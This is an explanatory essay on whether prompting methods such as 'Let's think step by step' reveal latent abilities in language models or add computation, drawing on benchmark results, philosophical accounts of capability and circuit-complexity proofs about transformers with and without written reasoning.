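# Do prompting discoveries reveal latent capability or add new computation?

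## What a prompt can change in a fixed model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set in training and fixed afterwards, and on its prompt, the text a user gives it. Researchers have repeatedly found that rewording the prompt raises a model's score on a test, sometimes to several times what it was, with no change to the weights. One explanation is that the model already had the ability and the earlier prompt failed to bring it out. The other is that the new prompt makes the model do more computation on each question, by generating more text or more attempts, and that the model has the ability only when it does that extra computation. The difference matters to anyone who tests a model before deciding how to release it, because a low score can result from a weak model, a poor prompt or too little computation.

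### From prompt to answer

The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each layer of the network then computes a new list of numbers for every token, using the previous layer's results for that token and the tokens before it. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

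A separate rule then selects one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a second run can give a different answer. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text, repeating this until it reaches a stop signal or a length limit. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, breaks this loop into its separate operations and points out that a wrong answer can depend on any of them, including how the text was split into tokens and which rule selects the next one. A prompt affects the loop only by changing the tokens that the first pass reads and, through them, the tokens that follow.

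When a prompt asks for an answer with no reasoning before it, and that answer is a single token, the model produces it in one forward pass. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, has 28 layers, so it has to get from the question to that token in 28 sequential layers. A longer prompt doesn't change this number. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes longer input as widening the computation without deepening it, since each layer reads only from the layer below. Depth grows only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input. If GPT-J writes 50 tokens of working before the answer token, it makes 51 passes, and a result can travel through up to 51 × 28 = 1,428 layers on its way to the answer, though the model won't necessarily make use of that depth.

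Such text is called a chain of thought, which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. Besides extra passes, it gives the model somewhere to keep results. *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) contrasts transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with older recurrent networks, which pass their internal state from one time step to the next. In a transformer, the internal state moves up through the layers, and the generated token carries a finished result back to the first layer. Once the model has written "8 golf balls", every later pass can start from the 8. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) likens such tokens to the variables of a program and concludes that having the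 intermediate values matters more than the form they take. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, show formally that written steps let a transformer carry out serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before.

Extra tokens take time and money, so whoever runs a test sets a test budget, explicitly or by default. This is the total of tokens, attempts, time or money allowed for each task. A model may use only part of it. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a comparison of prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions, models on a medium reasoning setting averaged between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, which was 7% to 20% of their allowance. The budget alone therefore gives little idea of how much computation produced a score.

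### One added sentence

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known case of a prompt that greatly raised a model's score. The experiments mainly used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The direct prompt gave the question followed by "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model had to complete. The alternative put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write up to 128 tokens. The program then gave the question and the working back to the model, with a closing phrase that asked for the answer, and took the first number the model produced.

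In one example from Kojima and colleagues, a juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, half of the golf balls are blue, and the task is to find the number of blue golf balls. The model answered 8 when prompted directly. With the added sentence, it wrote that half of 16 is 8, that half of those are blue, and that the answer is 4.

Kojima and colleagues ran the comparison on MultiArith, a set of 600 short, multi-step arithmetic problems, and on GSM8K, whose 1,319 test problems in school mathematics are longer and harder. On MultiArith, adding the sentence raised the number of correct answers from about 106 to about 472. The table gives the percentages, along with results for some of the other conditions they reported. PaLM, in the last three rows, was a Google model with 540 billion weights. All these results come from older models and don't show how a current model does arithmetic.

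| Model and prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, direct answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| text-davinci-002, eight solved examples without working | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| text-davinci-002, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| text-davinci-002, eight solved examples with working | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| PaLM, direct answer | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| PaLM, "Let's think step by step" | 66.1 | 43.0 |
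| PaLM, the same sentence, many samples and a vote | 89.0 | 70.1 |

### Four things that can change together

A better prompt may only clarify the task or the answer format. With the old prompt, the model may have given correct answers in a form that the scoring program could not read. The same experiments include an example from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. When the direct prompt ended in "The answer (Yes or No) is", text-davinci-002 scored 12.7%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that many of its outputs were not a usable yes or no. When the prompt ended in "The answer is", still with no reasoning, the score was 54.3%. Step-by-step prompting scored 54.8% with the first style of ending and 52.3% with the second. Reasoning therefore appears to more than quadruple the score if only the first style is tested, but to lower it slightly if only the second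 is. The ending mattered far less on MultiArith, where the plainer one raised the direct score to 22.7%, still about 57 points below the step-by-step score.

A prompt can also supply information, such as a definition, formula or document, or a procedure for solving a type of problem. Wei and colleagues' technique does this by placing eight questions with written-out solutions before the real one. The content of the solutions matters. Kojima and colleagues got 27.0% on MultiArith with worked examples from a commonsense quiz, compared with 88.2% with worked examples in arithmetic. "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic or worked solution, though it loosely names a procedure, which is to divide the problem into steps.

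A prompt can also change how much text the model writes before its answer, and more text gives it more forward passes and more storage. The direct prompt required a number immediately, while the step-by-step prompt left room for 128 tokens.

Finally, an evaluator can combine a prompt with more samples and a way to choose among them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) describes one such method, which samples several chains of thought for the same question and takes the most common final answer. Accuracy in those experiments rose as the number of chains increased from 1 to 40. In the PaLM rows above, voting adds 27 points on GSM8K over the sentence alone. Such a score measures the model combined with a voting rule and several times as many tokens. The main result for text-davinci-002 did not involve voting, since Kojima and colleagues used greedy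 decoding and took one answer per question.

So for MultiArith, the design rules out extra samples as an explanation, and format can account for only a few points. It is much harder to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the added text. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen sentences in the same place. "First," alone reached 77.3% and "Let's think" 57.5%, while "Abrakadabra!" got 15.5% and "It's a beautiful day" 13.1%, both below the direct prompt. These scores don't show whether the meaning of the sentence or the extra text raised accuracy, because the wordings that suggested a way of working were mostly the ones that produced more text. In the sample outputs, all for one problem about Halloween candy, most of the useful sentences led to several lines of working. After "Abrakadabra!" the model wrote one short sentence with a wrong number in it, and after "It's a beautiful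 day" it wrote nothing before the answer.

Separating the effect of the working's content from the effect of its length takes an experiment that changes one and keeps the other fixed. Boman proposes comparing a direct answer with answers given after the model's own working, correct working inserted from outside, slightly corrupted working, and irrelevant text of the same length. However, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that meaningless tokens also shift the positions of the other tokens and the pattern of attention (which tokens the model draws on and how strongly), so a gain from irrelevant text may not come from extra computation alone.

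### Hidden ability, added work, or steps that had to be carried out

On one reading, the added sentence uncovered a latent capability, meaning an ability that the model had but did not show under the elicitation method first used. An elicitation method is everything an evaluator chooses in order to get a model with fixed weights to perform a task. Kojima and colleagues lean toward this reading and describe knowledge "hidden inside LLMs". A strong argument for it is that five words with no arithmetic in them can hardly have taught the model arithmetic, so whatever it used to solve the problems must have been in the weights.

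The failures of weaker models support the same conclusion. Given the same sentence and a problem about cupcakes, GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model, repeated one statement about a boy eating cupcakes until it ran out of tokens, and GPT-J printed "Step 1:" through "Step 25:" with no text after any label. Both models had the extra passes but produced no useful reasoning with them. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a small Llama model, prompts as different as "Think" and "Solve carefully" activate the same internal feature as the step-by-step prompt, with similar accuracy. This is what one would expect if the wording activates something already present. *ReasonLab* suggests that some models may already do part of the reasoning implicitly while giving a direct answer, in which case written reasoning exposes the computation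 without adding to it.

The rival reading is that prompting adds computation, meaning processing that takes place only because the model generates more tokens or more samples. In these experiments, text-davinci-002 never did well on MultiArith without written working. Eight solved examples made the task and format clear, but the model still got two in three answers wrong. An obvious explanation is that the model's fixed number of layers limits how much serial computation it can do per token. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues for a different account but grants that theory and experiment both support extra serial computation as a source of the gains. It objects that computation alone leaves too much unexplained, such as why a model's internal state can encode whether an answer is correct before the model has fully written it out.

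The two readings are more compatible than they seem. Each step may have been within the model's ability while the answer still depended on carrying the steps out in order. The juggler question fits this account, since the direct answer, 8, is the correct result of the first halving and only the second is missing. One example proves little, but the benchmarks show the same pattern on a larger scale. On SingleEq and AddSub, two sets of easier problems that do not need several steps, Kojima and colleagues found no real change between direct and step-by-step prompting. Accuracy went from 74.6% to 78.0% on SingleEq and from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub. The large gain came on MultiArith, where the arithmetic is just as simple but each problem takes more steps.

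A person who knows the multiplication tables but needs paper to multiply four-digit numbers is in a similar position. The person learns nothing from the paper but can't get the answer without it. Whether we say the person can multiply such numbers depends on whether we mean with or without paper. Likewise, whether we say a language model can do a task depends on what we mean by "having a capability".

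This mixed reading is also easier to refute than a simple compromise would be. If it is right, written reasoning should help little when one step is enough or when the model cannot do the steps at all, and the 2022 results fit both predictions. The gain on a given problem should also shrink as newer models fit more steps into a pass. *Think Fast* (2026) tests models without written reasoning and estimates how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The estimate is under 0.01 minutes for GPT-2. For GPT-5.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 62 minutes. It is this wide partly because some tasks that take people hours require the model only to read and judge. Even the low end is far above the GPT-2 estimate, and a problem that needed written reasoning in 2022 may well need none today.

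## What it means for a model to have a capability

A claim about capability concerns what a model could do, but a test score records only what it did under one set of conditions. An evaluator therefore needs a rule for inferring capability from scores. Proposed rules differ in how they treat prompting. Under one, a better prompt can only reveal an ability the model already had. Under another, whether the model has the ability depends on how many tokens and attempts the evaluator allows.

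### Competence and performance

Since Noam Chomsky's work of 1965, linguists and psychologists have distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Good performance can mislead too, since a student who cheats may do well without knowing the subject. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define both terms without mentioning knowledge, a concept that might not apply to a program. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

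Hu and Frank asked language models which of two sentences was better English, for example "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences, and these were often more accurate than the explicit answers. Reading off a probability gives a model no room for extra reasoning, so this is a clear case of an ability that the question failed to bring out.

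*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to current language models as it does to people. People find sentences harder to understand with each added level of nested clauses, and linguists usually attribute this to limited working memory, not ignorance of the grammar. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change a model's behaviour on such sentences. That is plausible for a single forward pass but harder to defend once a model can write out its working, which is how Kojima and colleagues raised arithmetic scores so much.

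### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, build a definition of capability on the same distinction. They define the model as the function that the weights and architecture compute, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. Everything else is a background condition, including the program that splits text into tokens, the rule that selects the next token, and the prompting strategy, by which they mean any procedure for turning a question into an input. They compare background conditions to the lighting in a room where an expert tells Ming vases from forgeries. The expert still has his expertise when bad light causes him to make mistakes.

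The evaluator then fixes a set of questions and a condition for success. For adding two-digit numbers, the questions could be pairs of numbers and success could be the correct sum. To have the capability, a model must succeed reliably across many questions, because a single correct answer could be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. With enough luck, UNIFORM could write any text a language model can, but nobody would say it can do arithmetic.

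This leads to what they call the orthodox analysis, which they think most machine-learning practitioners use implicitly. On this analysis, a model can do X if and only if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. A failure under a bad prompt is then only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a better prompt may exist.

However, a model can reliably give correct answers by doing something else. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it has only followed an instruction to print a number. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained by its being directed at X. As shorthand, they say that a model whose output is best explained this way "tries"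 to do X. The word doesn't imply a will or intention, and a model can try and fail.

To check whether a model is trying to do a task, an evaluator edits the input. The output should change when the edit matters to the task and stay the same when it doesn't. The table applies this test to addition. Harding and Sharadin discuss the first three rows, and the UNIFORM row follows from their definition of UNIFORM.

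| Input | Change 23 to 24 | Write "plus" for "+" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 57 becomes 58 | stays 57 | yes |
| The same question after "Whatever I ask, output 57" | stays 57 | stays 57 | no |
| The same question after an instruction to output a random number from 50 to 60 | usually changes | usually changes | no |
| Any question, given to UNIFORM | changes | changes | no |

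The evaluator discards outputs where the model wasn't trying to do the task and measures how often the rest are correct. If only a few outputs remain, the evidence is weak.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test can't separate two abilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions, and that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any edit matters. In these cases, they suggest looking inside the model. The test as written also works best with greedy decoding. If the program samples its tokens, the output can change even when the prompt doesn't, so the evaluator has to compare how often each answer appears before and after an edit.

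It can also be unclear whether a model that uses a shortcut is doing the task or something else. BERT, an early Google language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, partly by checking whether the sentences shared words. Harding and Sharadin treat this as success by coincidence, because the shortcut failed on examples built to defeat it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses the same case to ask whether a model can rely on a heuristic and still be competent, since BERT's success is what needs explaining. The disagreement narrows once we specify the range of questions. Harding and Sharadin accept that someone whose heuristic correctly judged whether each vase was forged, for every vase, would be able to detect forgeries.

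On their account, solved examples help partly by getting the model to try the right task, while a chain of thought doesn't affect whether the model tries but makes success more likely when it does. Neither kind of prompt can create a capability, because the definition requires only that suitable conditions exist, and they exist whether or not anyone has found them. If text-davinci-002's step-by-step score on MultiArith counts as reliable enough, the model could solve those problems before Kojima and colleagues tried their sentence, and its low direct-answer score was a failure of performance.

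### Where 50,000 reasoning tokens belong

This conclusion depends on counting the prompt and the sampling as background. Harding and Sharadin also use a rule, the fixed point perspective, to decide what belongs to the model. If evaluators hold a feature of the surrounding software fixed across all evaluations, it makes sense to treat that feature as part of the model. They add that when this software becomes especially complex, for example when it chains together many interactions with a language model, it seems appropriate to speak of a new model, which can have abilities the old one lacked.

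Measured by computation, a model looks like a different machine when it writes long reasoning before answering. If a model with GPT-J's 28 layers writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before a one-token answer, a result can pass through up to about 1.4 million layers on its way to the answer, compared with 28 for a direct answer.

Under the fixed point rule, though, the chain is normally a background condition. Evaluators often vary the length of reasoning, and the software is simple because it only repeats the ordinary loop. The function that Harding and Sharadin call the model scores candidates for a single next token, so even a two-token answer needs the loop. If repeating the loop made a new model, the model would change whenever it wrote a second token. No length between two and 50,000 tokens is an obvious cutoff for counting the result as a new model.

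The verdict changes if a developer leaves long reasoning always on, because every evaluation then uses it and it becomes part of the model. The same weights would count as different models depending on which settings the developer offers. Harding and Sharadin can accept this because they regard the model's boundary as largely a convention, which evaluators should choose for its usefulness. But a convention about what counts as part of the model doesn't determine whether the extra tokens added an ability.

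Millière and Rathkopf argue firmly for hidden ability. They class a small allowance of reasoning tokens as a computational bottleneck, which can mask competence much as nerves can mask what a student knows. One of their examples is Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation without writing any text. In the test sentence, someone putting glow sticks in jars has to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model must fill in what that was. After a few rounds of computation, its leading answer is "jars". After more rounds, it is "glow sticks", which is correct. They conclude that the extra computation revealed a latent competence.

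The phrase "ideal conditions" is the weak point in Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence. Better light lets Kevin see the vase, but he still has to make the judgement, whereas extra rounds of computation perform some of the steps that produce the answer. For unfair task demands, Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal success. They don't extend this criterion to computation, but if one does, reasoning tokens look like part of the competence, because they help explain why the model succeeds. The word "ideal" also sets no upper limit. If ideal conditions include 50,000 tokens, it's unclear why they should exclude 50 million.

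Still, room to write isn't enough for a model to succeed. GPT-2 and GPT-J had room to reason and wrote nothing useful. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a study of training with automatically checked answers, point out that the success probabilities of successive steps multiply if the steps are independent. On that assumption, if each of 50,000 tokens has a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the answer, the whole chain succeeds less than 1% of the time. A model that benefits from such a long chain must either make very few errors or correct them as it goes, and its weights have to supply that skill. Success with a long chain is therefore good evidence about the weights, but it shows only that the model can do the task with 50,000 tokens, and the same model may be unable to do it with 50.

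### Accessible support

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make the budget part of the definition. They study post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. They call this training elicitation if it raises the probability of behaviours the model could already produce, and creation if it changes which behaviours the model can practically reach.

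A probability above zero isn't enough for a behaviour to be within reach. A language model gives some probability to a vast number of token sequences, including proofs and programs that nobody would ever see it write. Li and Liu therefore define accessible support as the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce under finite budgets. They picture it as a landscape:

- Behaviours in basins appear reliably under ordinary sampling.
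- Behaviours in tails are rare in a single attempt but appear when the evaluator draws many samples.
- Behaviours behind barriers require a run of unlikely or unstable intermediate steps, as in long reasoning or tool use, and ordinary sampling doesn't reliably get through them.

A model gives some behaviours no probability and can produce them only with new information, tools or learning. How easily a model can produce a behaviour, if at all, depends on the base model, the decoding method, the signal used to judge answers, and the compute budget.

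Li and Liu use a formula to show that a large jump in score does not necessarily mean training created a new capability. Suppose training rewards good responses but penalises departures from the original model. The optimal new probability of response y to prompt x is then proportional to p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β), where p₀ is the original probability, R is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If one response starts at 0.1% and another at 50%, the rare one overtakes the common one once its reward advantage exceeds β × ln 500, or about 6.2β. Near that point, a small change in reward can turn a rare answer that the model could already produce into its usual one. A response with an original probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

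The idea of a finite budget and the landscape both apply to prompting. Li and Liu's evidence for a tail does too, because an evaluator can draw more samples under the old prompt and check whether the behaviour appears.

The formula for post-training doesn't apply to prompting. Post-training keeps the prompt x fixed and changes the probabilities the model assigns to responses, whereas a new prompt changes x and leaves the function p₀ unchanged. The responses to the new prompt need not be close to those for the old one, so a single sentence can make a hard-to-reach solution easy to reach. The effect lasts only while the prompt is present. A claim that a prompt created a capability can only be about the weights, the prompt and the budget together.

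The account also has a gap when applied to prompting. Li and Liu use the same prompt to compare models before and after training, so they don't need to limit what the prompt may contain. If an evaluator may use any prompt, almost any short answer is in a basin, because the prompt can state it. For prompting, the budget therefore has to limit the information in the prompt as well as the tokens and samples.

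*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a theoretical preprint by a master's student, distinguishes what a system's information and tools support in principle from what the system can achieve at a given budget. More computation, such as longer reasoning or search, can expand only what the system achieves, while new evidence or a new tool can also change what is possible in principle. In one example, a system must say whether two random bits differ. If it sees only one bit, it will be right half the time however long it reasons, but seeing the other bit makes a perfect score possible.

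Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no unique way of estimating it, so they don't say exactly where a tail ends and a barrier begins, which is a weakness. But the question about 50,000 tokens is easy to answer on their account. If the model reliably solves a task with that many tokens and never with 50, the solution is in a basin at the larger budget and out of reach at the smaller one.

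### Four cases

Suppose a prompt says "The answer is 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. A model could answer correctly by copying the hint, a case that Harding and Sharadin exclude with their condition about trying. If the evaluator changes 23 to 24 and leaves the hint alone, a model that is copying will still output 57. This test works only if the hint stays the same when the question changes. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy so broadly that it could include a program that works out every sum and inserts the result. The output would then follow each change to the numbers even if the model only copied, and a careless evaluator would think the model was adding.

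Li and Liu have no equivalent condition. On their account, new information can expand what a model reaches, so if the behaviour is "output 57", the hint brings it within reach. Getting the right verdict requires describing the behaviour as "add the two numbers" and then using a test like Harding and Sharadin's to check that the model is adding them.

A prompt that teaches the model an unknown procedure is instead a problem for Harding and Sharadin's account. Suppose a prompt defines a new operation, a ★ b, as three times a plus b, and the model then applies the rule correctly to new pairs of numbers. Its outputs change with the numbers but not with rewording, so it passes the test for trying. Because it succeeds reliably under some prompt, their account oddly implies that the model could already perform the operation before anyone had invented it. It is more natural to say that the model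 could already follow a simple arithmetic rule and that the prompt supplied the rule. Li and Liu's treatment of new information fits this description better, as does Liu's example of the missing bit.

Many prompts fall between a reminder and a lesson. Liu counts searching through evidence the system already has as using its existing capability, and obtaining a missing fact as changing that capability. The same distinction can be applied to procedures. If a model can state a method when asked, a prompt that states the method adds little. "Let's think step by step" is easy to classify because it contains no method for any particular problem. The written-out solutions in Wei and colleagues' prompts are harder to classify because they might remind a model of a method it knows or teach it one it doesn't.

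A person who can multiply large numbers only on paper is the closest parallel to chain of thought. Harding and Sharadin treat the paper as a background condition, so on their view the person can multiply. Millière and Rathkopf use almost the same example, a student who fails a problem in her head but solves it with pen and paper. They treat the failure as a limit on processing. On Li and Liu's account, the person can multiply with paper but not without it.

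Someone who knows the multiplication tables but needs paper to work out a product has a "latent ability" that someone who never learned the tables lacks. But that ability doesn't help anyone who needs the product during a conversation, without paper. "Latent" correctly describes the person's knowledge, but it is misleading about what the person can do at that moment.

The last case is a correct answer that turns up once in a million samples. Whether it is evidence of skill depends on how likely the answer was by chance. Random guessing would find a six-digit answer about once in 900,000 attempts, so this success rate is no evidence of skill. But a long working program would practically never come from random tokens, so even one success is evidence of some relevant skill.

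Suppose the success isn't luck and each attempt has a one in a million chance of succeeding. An evaluator then needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, plus some way of recognising it. For Li and Liu, the behaviour is in a tail if the budget covers that many samples and out of reach if it doesn't. Harding and Sharadin require reliability, which a single attempt lacks. But they count the sampling procedure as background, and a procedure that draws three million samples and keeps the one that passes a check would succeed reliably. Their definition leaves open whether that procedure is acceptable.

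They address the missing quantities in two footnotes. In one, they suggest measuring how practically available an action is to a model by the probability of the outputs that would carry it out. In the other, they note that some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, may be a concern even if the model shows them in only one situation, so the required reliability depends on the ability.

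Wang and colleagues count a problem as feasible if the model solves it in at least 12.5% of attempts. Below about 2.3%, a limit they derive from seeing no success in 128 samples, they count the model as incapable. Their example is a problem with five steps, each of which succeeds 30% of the time. All five succeed with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so they class the model as incapable of solving it. But at that rate, the model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 samples and a 91% chance in 1,000, so "incapable" here means incapable with roughly the number of samples they chose.

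### Claims that need a budget

Some claims about latent capability don't require specifying a budget. If two prompts allow the same tokens and attempts and supply the same information, a higher score under one shows that the other understated the model's capability. Hu and Frank's grammar results are an example, as is the small gain on MultiArith from a plainer ending to the direct prompt. Claims about missing information don't require a budget either, since no amount of reasoning will recover a random bit that the system never saw.

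When the better method also uses more tokens or samples, a claim about capability needs to state the budget. Without it, both "the model had a latent ability to do X" and "the prompt created the ability to do X" are incomplete. The budget matters most for claims that a model can't do X, because a model that fails in 128 attempts might succeed in 1,000.

Harding and Sharadin's account can accommodate this because it recognises both general abilities and abilities specific to a deployment, where some background conditions stay fixed. In their example, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful text but can't exercise it there. An evaluator can fix the token limit and number of samples in the same way. To exclude prompts that give the answer away, the evaluator can use the account's test of whether a model is trying.

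In the 2022 result, text-davinci-002 solves 78.7% of MultiArith problems in one greedy attempt, with up to 128 tokens of working and a prompt that contains no arithmetic. The weights could already produce this result under these conditions before anyone tried the prompt, so in this sense the ability was latent. This doesn't mean the model could solve those problems without the working, and its direct-answer scores give no sign that it could.

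## What theory proves about prompts and extra tokens

Trying many prompts without getting a correct direct answer doesn't show that a model needs to write out steps, because an untried prompt might work. A proof can show that it does, at least for an idealised transformer. Theorists ask which problems such a transformer could solve with the best possible weights. If no weights let it solve a problem directly, but some let it solve the problem by writing out steps, then the steps add an ability that no wording of the prompt could have brought out of a single forward pass.

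### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them n times. The model reads the list of swaps and must give the final order. With four swaps, the working looks like this:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 4 and 5 | C E B A D |

Each row depends only on the row before it and the next swap. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a lookup table with 1,200 entries covers every step, however long the list of swaps is. A transformer that writes down the order after each swap can work the same way, by reading the latest order, looking up the result of the next swap and writing that down. Later steps are therefore no harder than the first.

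A model that answers directly has to compute the result in a fixed number of layers. It could work in parallel, combining the first swap with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, then merging those results in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 swaps this takes ten rounds. Every doubling of the list adds a round, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the layers can carry out. This is only an intuition, because a proof would have to rule out every faster method the layers might use, and nobody has done that in general.

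### Where a direct answer runs out

Complexity theorists sort problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of gates, each computing one bit from other bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how many steps must happen in sequence. In the first three classes below, size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.

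| Class | What it allows | The cups, for every n |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that read any number of bits | Provably impossible |
| TC0 | The same, plus gates that output whether most of their inputs are 1, which makes counting possible | Conjectured to be impossible |
| NC1 | Gates that read at most two bits, with depth that grows like the logarithm of n | Possible, by merging in pairs |
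| P | Any algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a power of n | Possible |

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0, but not that NC1 is larger than TC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an August 2026 survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, notes that it is still open whether TC0 equals P.

A transformer that answers directly sits near the top of this table. It has a fixed number of layers, and each layer does simple arithmetic on many tokens at once, so a circuit of fixed depth can imitate it. Its class depends on how precisely it stores numbers. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length n, which is enough to count positions in the input, the model can solve only problems in TC0. If the number of bits is fixed, it can solve only those in AC0. Li and colleagues proved a version of the AC0 result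 for models that round after every operation. They focus on fixed precision because real models use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers however long the input is.

The cup problem shows the difference between AC0 and TC0. Suppose every swap exchanges either positions 1 and 2 or positions 4 and 5. Cup A then ends where it began exactly when the number of swaps of positions 1 and 2 is even. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that no AC0 circuit can tell even from odd at every input length. A model with fixed depth and fixed precision must therefore fail on long enough lists of swaps, and this result doesn't depend on any conjecture. A TC0 circuit can solve this case by counting the swaps.

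When any two cups can change places, the order of the swaps matters, so counting them isn't enough. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if TC0 circuits could do it, they could solve every problem in NC1. Barrington allowed any rearrangement at each step, but every rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps, so tracking swaps is just as hard. Li and colleagues use his theorem to show that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can directly answer even whether the objects end in their starting order.

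### How many written tokens are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it writes before its answer by comparing it with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If a Turing machine can solve a problem in t steps, some transformer can solve it by writing about t tokens. The tokens don't give unlimited power, because a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. The table combines these results with later ones from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta.

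| Tokens written before the answer | Example for n = 1,000 | What the best weights can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | about 10 | At most TC0 |
| Proportional to n | about 1,000 | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the cups, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| A power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |
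| No limit | no limit | Anything that a computer can compute |

Perhaps surprisingly, the logarithmic number of steps in the second row still leaves a model within TC0, the same class as with no steps. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a looser bound, that a computer can solve these problems with memory proportional to log n. Li and colleagues tightened this to TC0 with a simple argument. If each token is a single bit, ten tokens can form only 1,024 different chains. A circuit can evaluate all of them in parallel and keep the one that the model would have written. This takes more gates but hardly any more depth, so the problem stays in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't name any concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

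With a number of tokens proportional to n, a model can solve the cups problem using the method in the first table. Some problems seem to require more tokens. One is finding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. A model that answers directly can't solve this problem unless several complexity classes turn out to be equal. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of tokens proportional to n² is enough.

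Less has been proved about how short the reasoning can be. For the cups, the minimum is at most proportional to n and, if the usual conjecture holds, above log n. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite 2025 work by Bavandpour and colleagues, who derived minimum reasoning lengths for a range of algorithmic problems. Those minimums are for transformers with hard attention, where each attention head uses only the highest-scoring tokens. Real models take a weighted average over all tokens, so the minimums don't automatically apply to them.

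Extra serial computation can also happen without written text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares written reasoning with looped models, which run their layers repeatedly on their own internal state, as Huginn-0125 does. In the paper's constructions, the number of written tokens grows with the size of the circuit for a problem, while the number of loops grows with its depth. For 1,024 swaps, merging in pairs takes ten rounds, so a looped model needs a small multiple of ten loops, while a model that writes its reasoning records 1,024 orders. The paper also extends the argument about short chains. A chain of (log n)² tokens splits into log n blocks of log n tokens each, and a fixed-depth circuit can replace each block, so the whole chain adds only as much depth as log n such circuits in a row. An advantage of written reasoning is that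 sampling its tokens at random lets a model estimate some quantities that are too hard to count exactly.

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues prove that for any circuit with T gates, there is a transformer of fixed depth that computes the same result by writing T tokens. In their proof, the transformer writes the value of one gate at a time. For example, a circuit with inputs x₁ and x₂ might compute NOT x₁ at its first gate and x₂ AND that result at its second. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the transformer writes 1 for the first gate and then 1 for the second.

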